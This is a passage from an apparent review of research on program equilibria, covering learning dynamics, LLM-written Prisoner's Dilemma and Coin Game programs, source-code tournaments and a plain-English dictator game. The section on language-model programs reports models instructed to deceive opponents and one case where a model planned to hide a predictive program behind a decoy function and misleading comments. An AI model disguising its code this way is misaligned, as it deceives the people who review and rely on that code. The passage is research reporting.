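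Todorov and colleagues prove this for symmetric games with two actions. They also ran simulations with 100 values of γ and 20 random starting points for each. In all four games they tested, the switch from defection to cooperation happened close to the predicted value of γ.

However, learning can lead to cooperation that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.7 and both parameters have reached 5, so both players almost always cooperate and get 3. If player 1 lowers her parameter a little, her payoff falls, so a player who learns in small steps stays where she is. But if she jumps to about −4.7, she cooperates only 23 per cent of the time while player 2 still cooperates 85 per cent of the time, and her average payoff rises to about 3.96. With γ = 1.5, no such deviation raises her payoff.

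The researchers set the coupling in these simulations, whereas a player in a program game decides how her program responds. When Todorov and colleagues let the coupling change through learning, players who started with strong coupling reached cooperation, but players who started with none didn't reliably reach it.

One of the four games is a version of Chicken, where symmetry can hide the conflict between the drivers. Without coupling, any difference between the drivers' parameters grows until one driver dares and the other swerves. Todorov and colleagues start the drivers with parameters that differ by only about 0.01, and this gap roughly triples over their 600 learning steps. The drivers therefore still behave almost alike when the simulation stops, so the results don't show which one would have swerved.

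### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi-K2 write Python programs for two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Each match lasted ten versions of the programs. Before writing a new version, the model was given the opponent's previous program and the history of play. The programs also received each other's current code when they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some copies of the model just to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive the opponent where this helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

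All three types generally did best against a cooperative opponent. The other two types exploited the cooperative programs only moderately, and the deceptive ones didn't substantially outscore their opponents. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the revisions. Cooperative programs mostly defended against the opponent's tactics, while deceptive programs tried to exploit the opponent most often and were the only type to use feints with any frequency.

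In one Coin Game match, the model planned to write a program that predicted its opponent's next move, and to disguise it with a decoy function and comments describing it as a simple rule. The finished program made the predictions but included neither the decoy nor the comments.

The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which sustains cooperation through repeated play rather than by reading code. This cooperation isn't an equilibrium when the number of rounds is known. Two tit-for-tat programs get 30 each over ten rounds, but a player who switches to a program that defects only in the last round gets 32.

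Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the three types of instruction. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. They describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but the test only shows that agents with one of the other two instructions couldn't spread, and some other program might still do better.

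A separate experiment tested whether models can write programs that cooperate without the identical text CliqueBot requires. Ten pairs of programs, written independently by DeepSeek-V3, had to judge how similar their opponent's code was to their own and cooperate on that basis. Over 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. The instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the similarity test may not explain all of this cooperation.

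Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several of these models 239 published strategies and asked which would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84 per cent of the time even when the names in the code were scrambled, so reading code wasn't the main obstacle. They also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's workings still did not converge to cooperative equilibria.

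### Tournaments and written strategies

People have also held Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which programs can read each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse opponents' code in a 2013 tournament failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and played randomly. The organisers of a 2014 tournament responded by adding a safe way to simulate opponents to the programming language.

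Glass replaces code with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Players value extra money less the more they have, so when the sum is 60, the other player gains about five times as much utility from an equal split as the dictator loses.

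"Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. When two copies of Mirror meet, their rules allow them either to both share or to both take. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, so this cooperation came partly from its interpretation.

Two of the strategies also treated unconditional sharers differently. "Cooperation coalition" takes from them because they reward exploiters, whereas "Chivalry" takes from any strategy that would exploit those sharers. Both are designed to support cooperation, but when paired, each took everything from the other.

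### Adding unequal demands

Conflicts of interest often led to failure in experiments without readable programs, such as those by Crawford and colleagues on focal points and by Stastny and colleagues on fairness rules.

This example shows what could happen if some programs in a population accepted only unequal payoffs. Suppose three programs play the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. The fair program accepts only (3, 3). The demanding program accepts only 4.25 for itself and 1.125 for its opponent. The compliant program accepts either of these outcomes. If two programs have no acceptable outcome in common, both defect. The table gives the row program's payoff.

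| | Meets fair | Meets compliant | Meets demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Compliant | 3 | 3 | 1.125 |
| Demanding | 1 | 4.25 | 1 |

In a population of mostly fair programs, a few demanding ones earn little and die out. But while demanding programs are present, compliant programs do slightly better than fair ones, so the compliant share slowly grows. Once more than about 62 per cent of the population is compliant, demanding programs earn more than 3 on average and spread. Under replicator dynamics, the fair programs then disappear, and the population settles at ten demanding programs for every compliant one. The average payoff falls from 3 to about 1.3.

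Glass describes a similar weakness in populations of conditional cooperators. When there are no exploiters, unconditional cooperators do as well as conditional ones, so they can become common enough for exploiters to return. Cooperation coalition prevents this by punishing anyone who shares with exploiters, but this means it punishes the most generous strategies.
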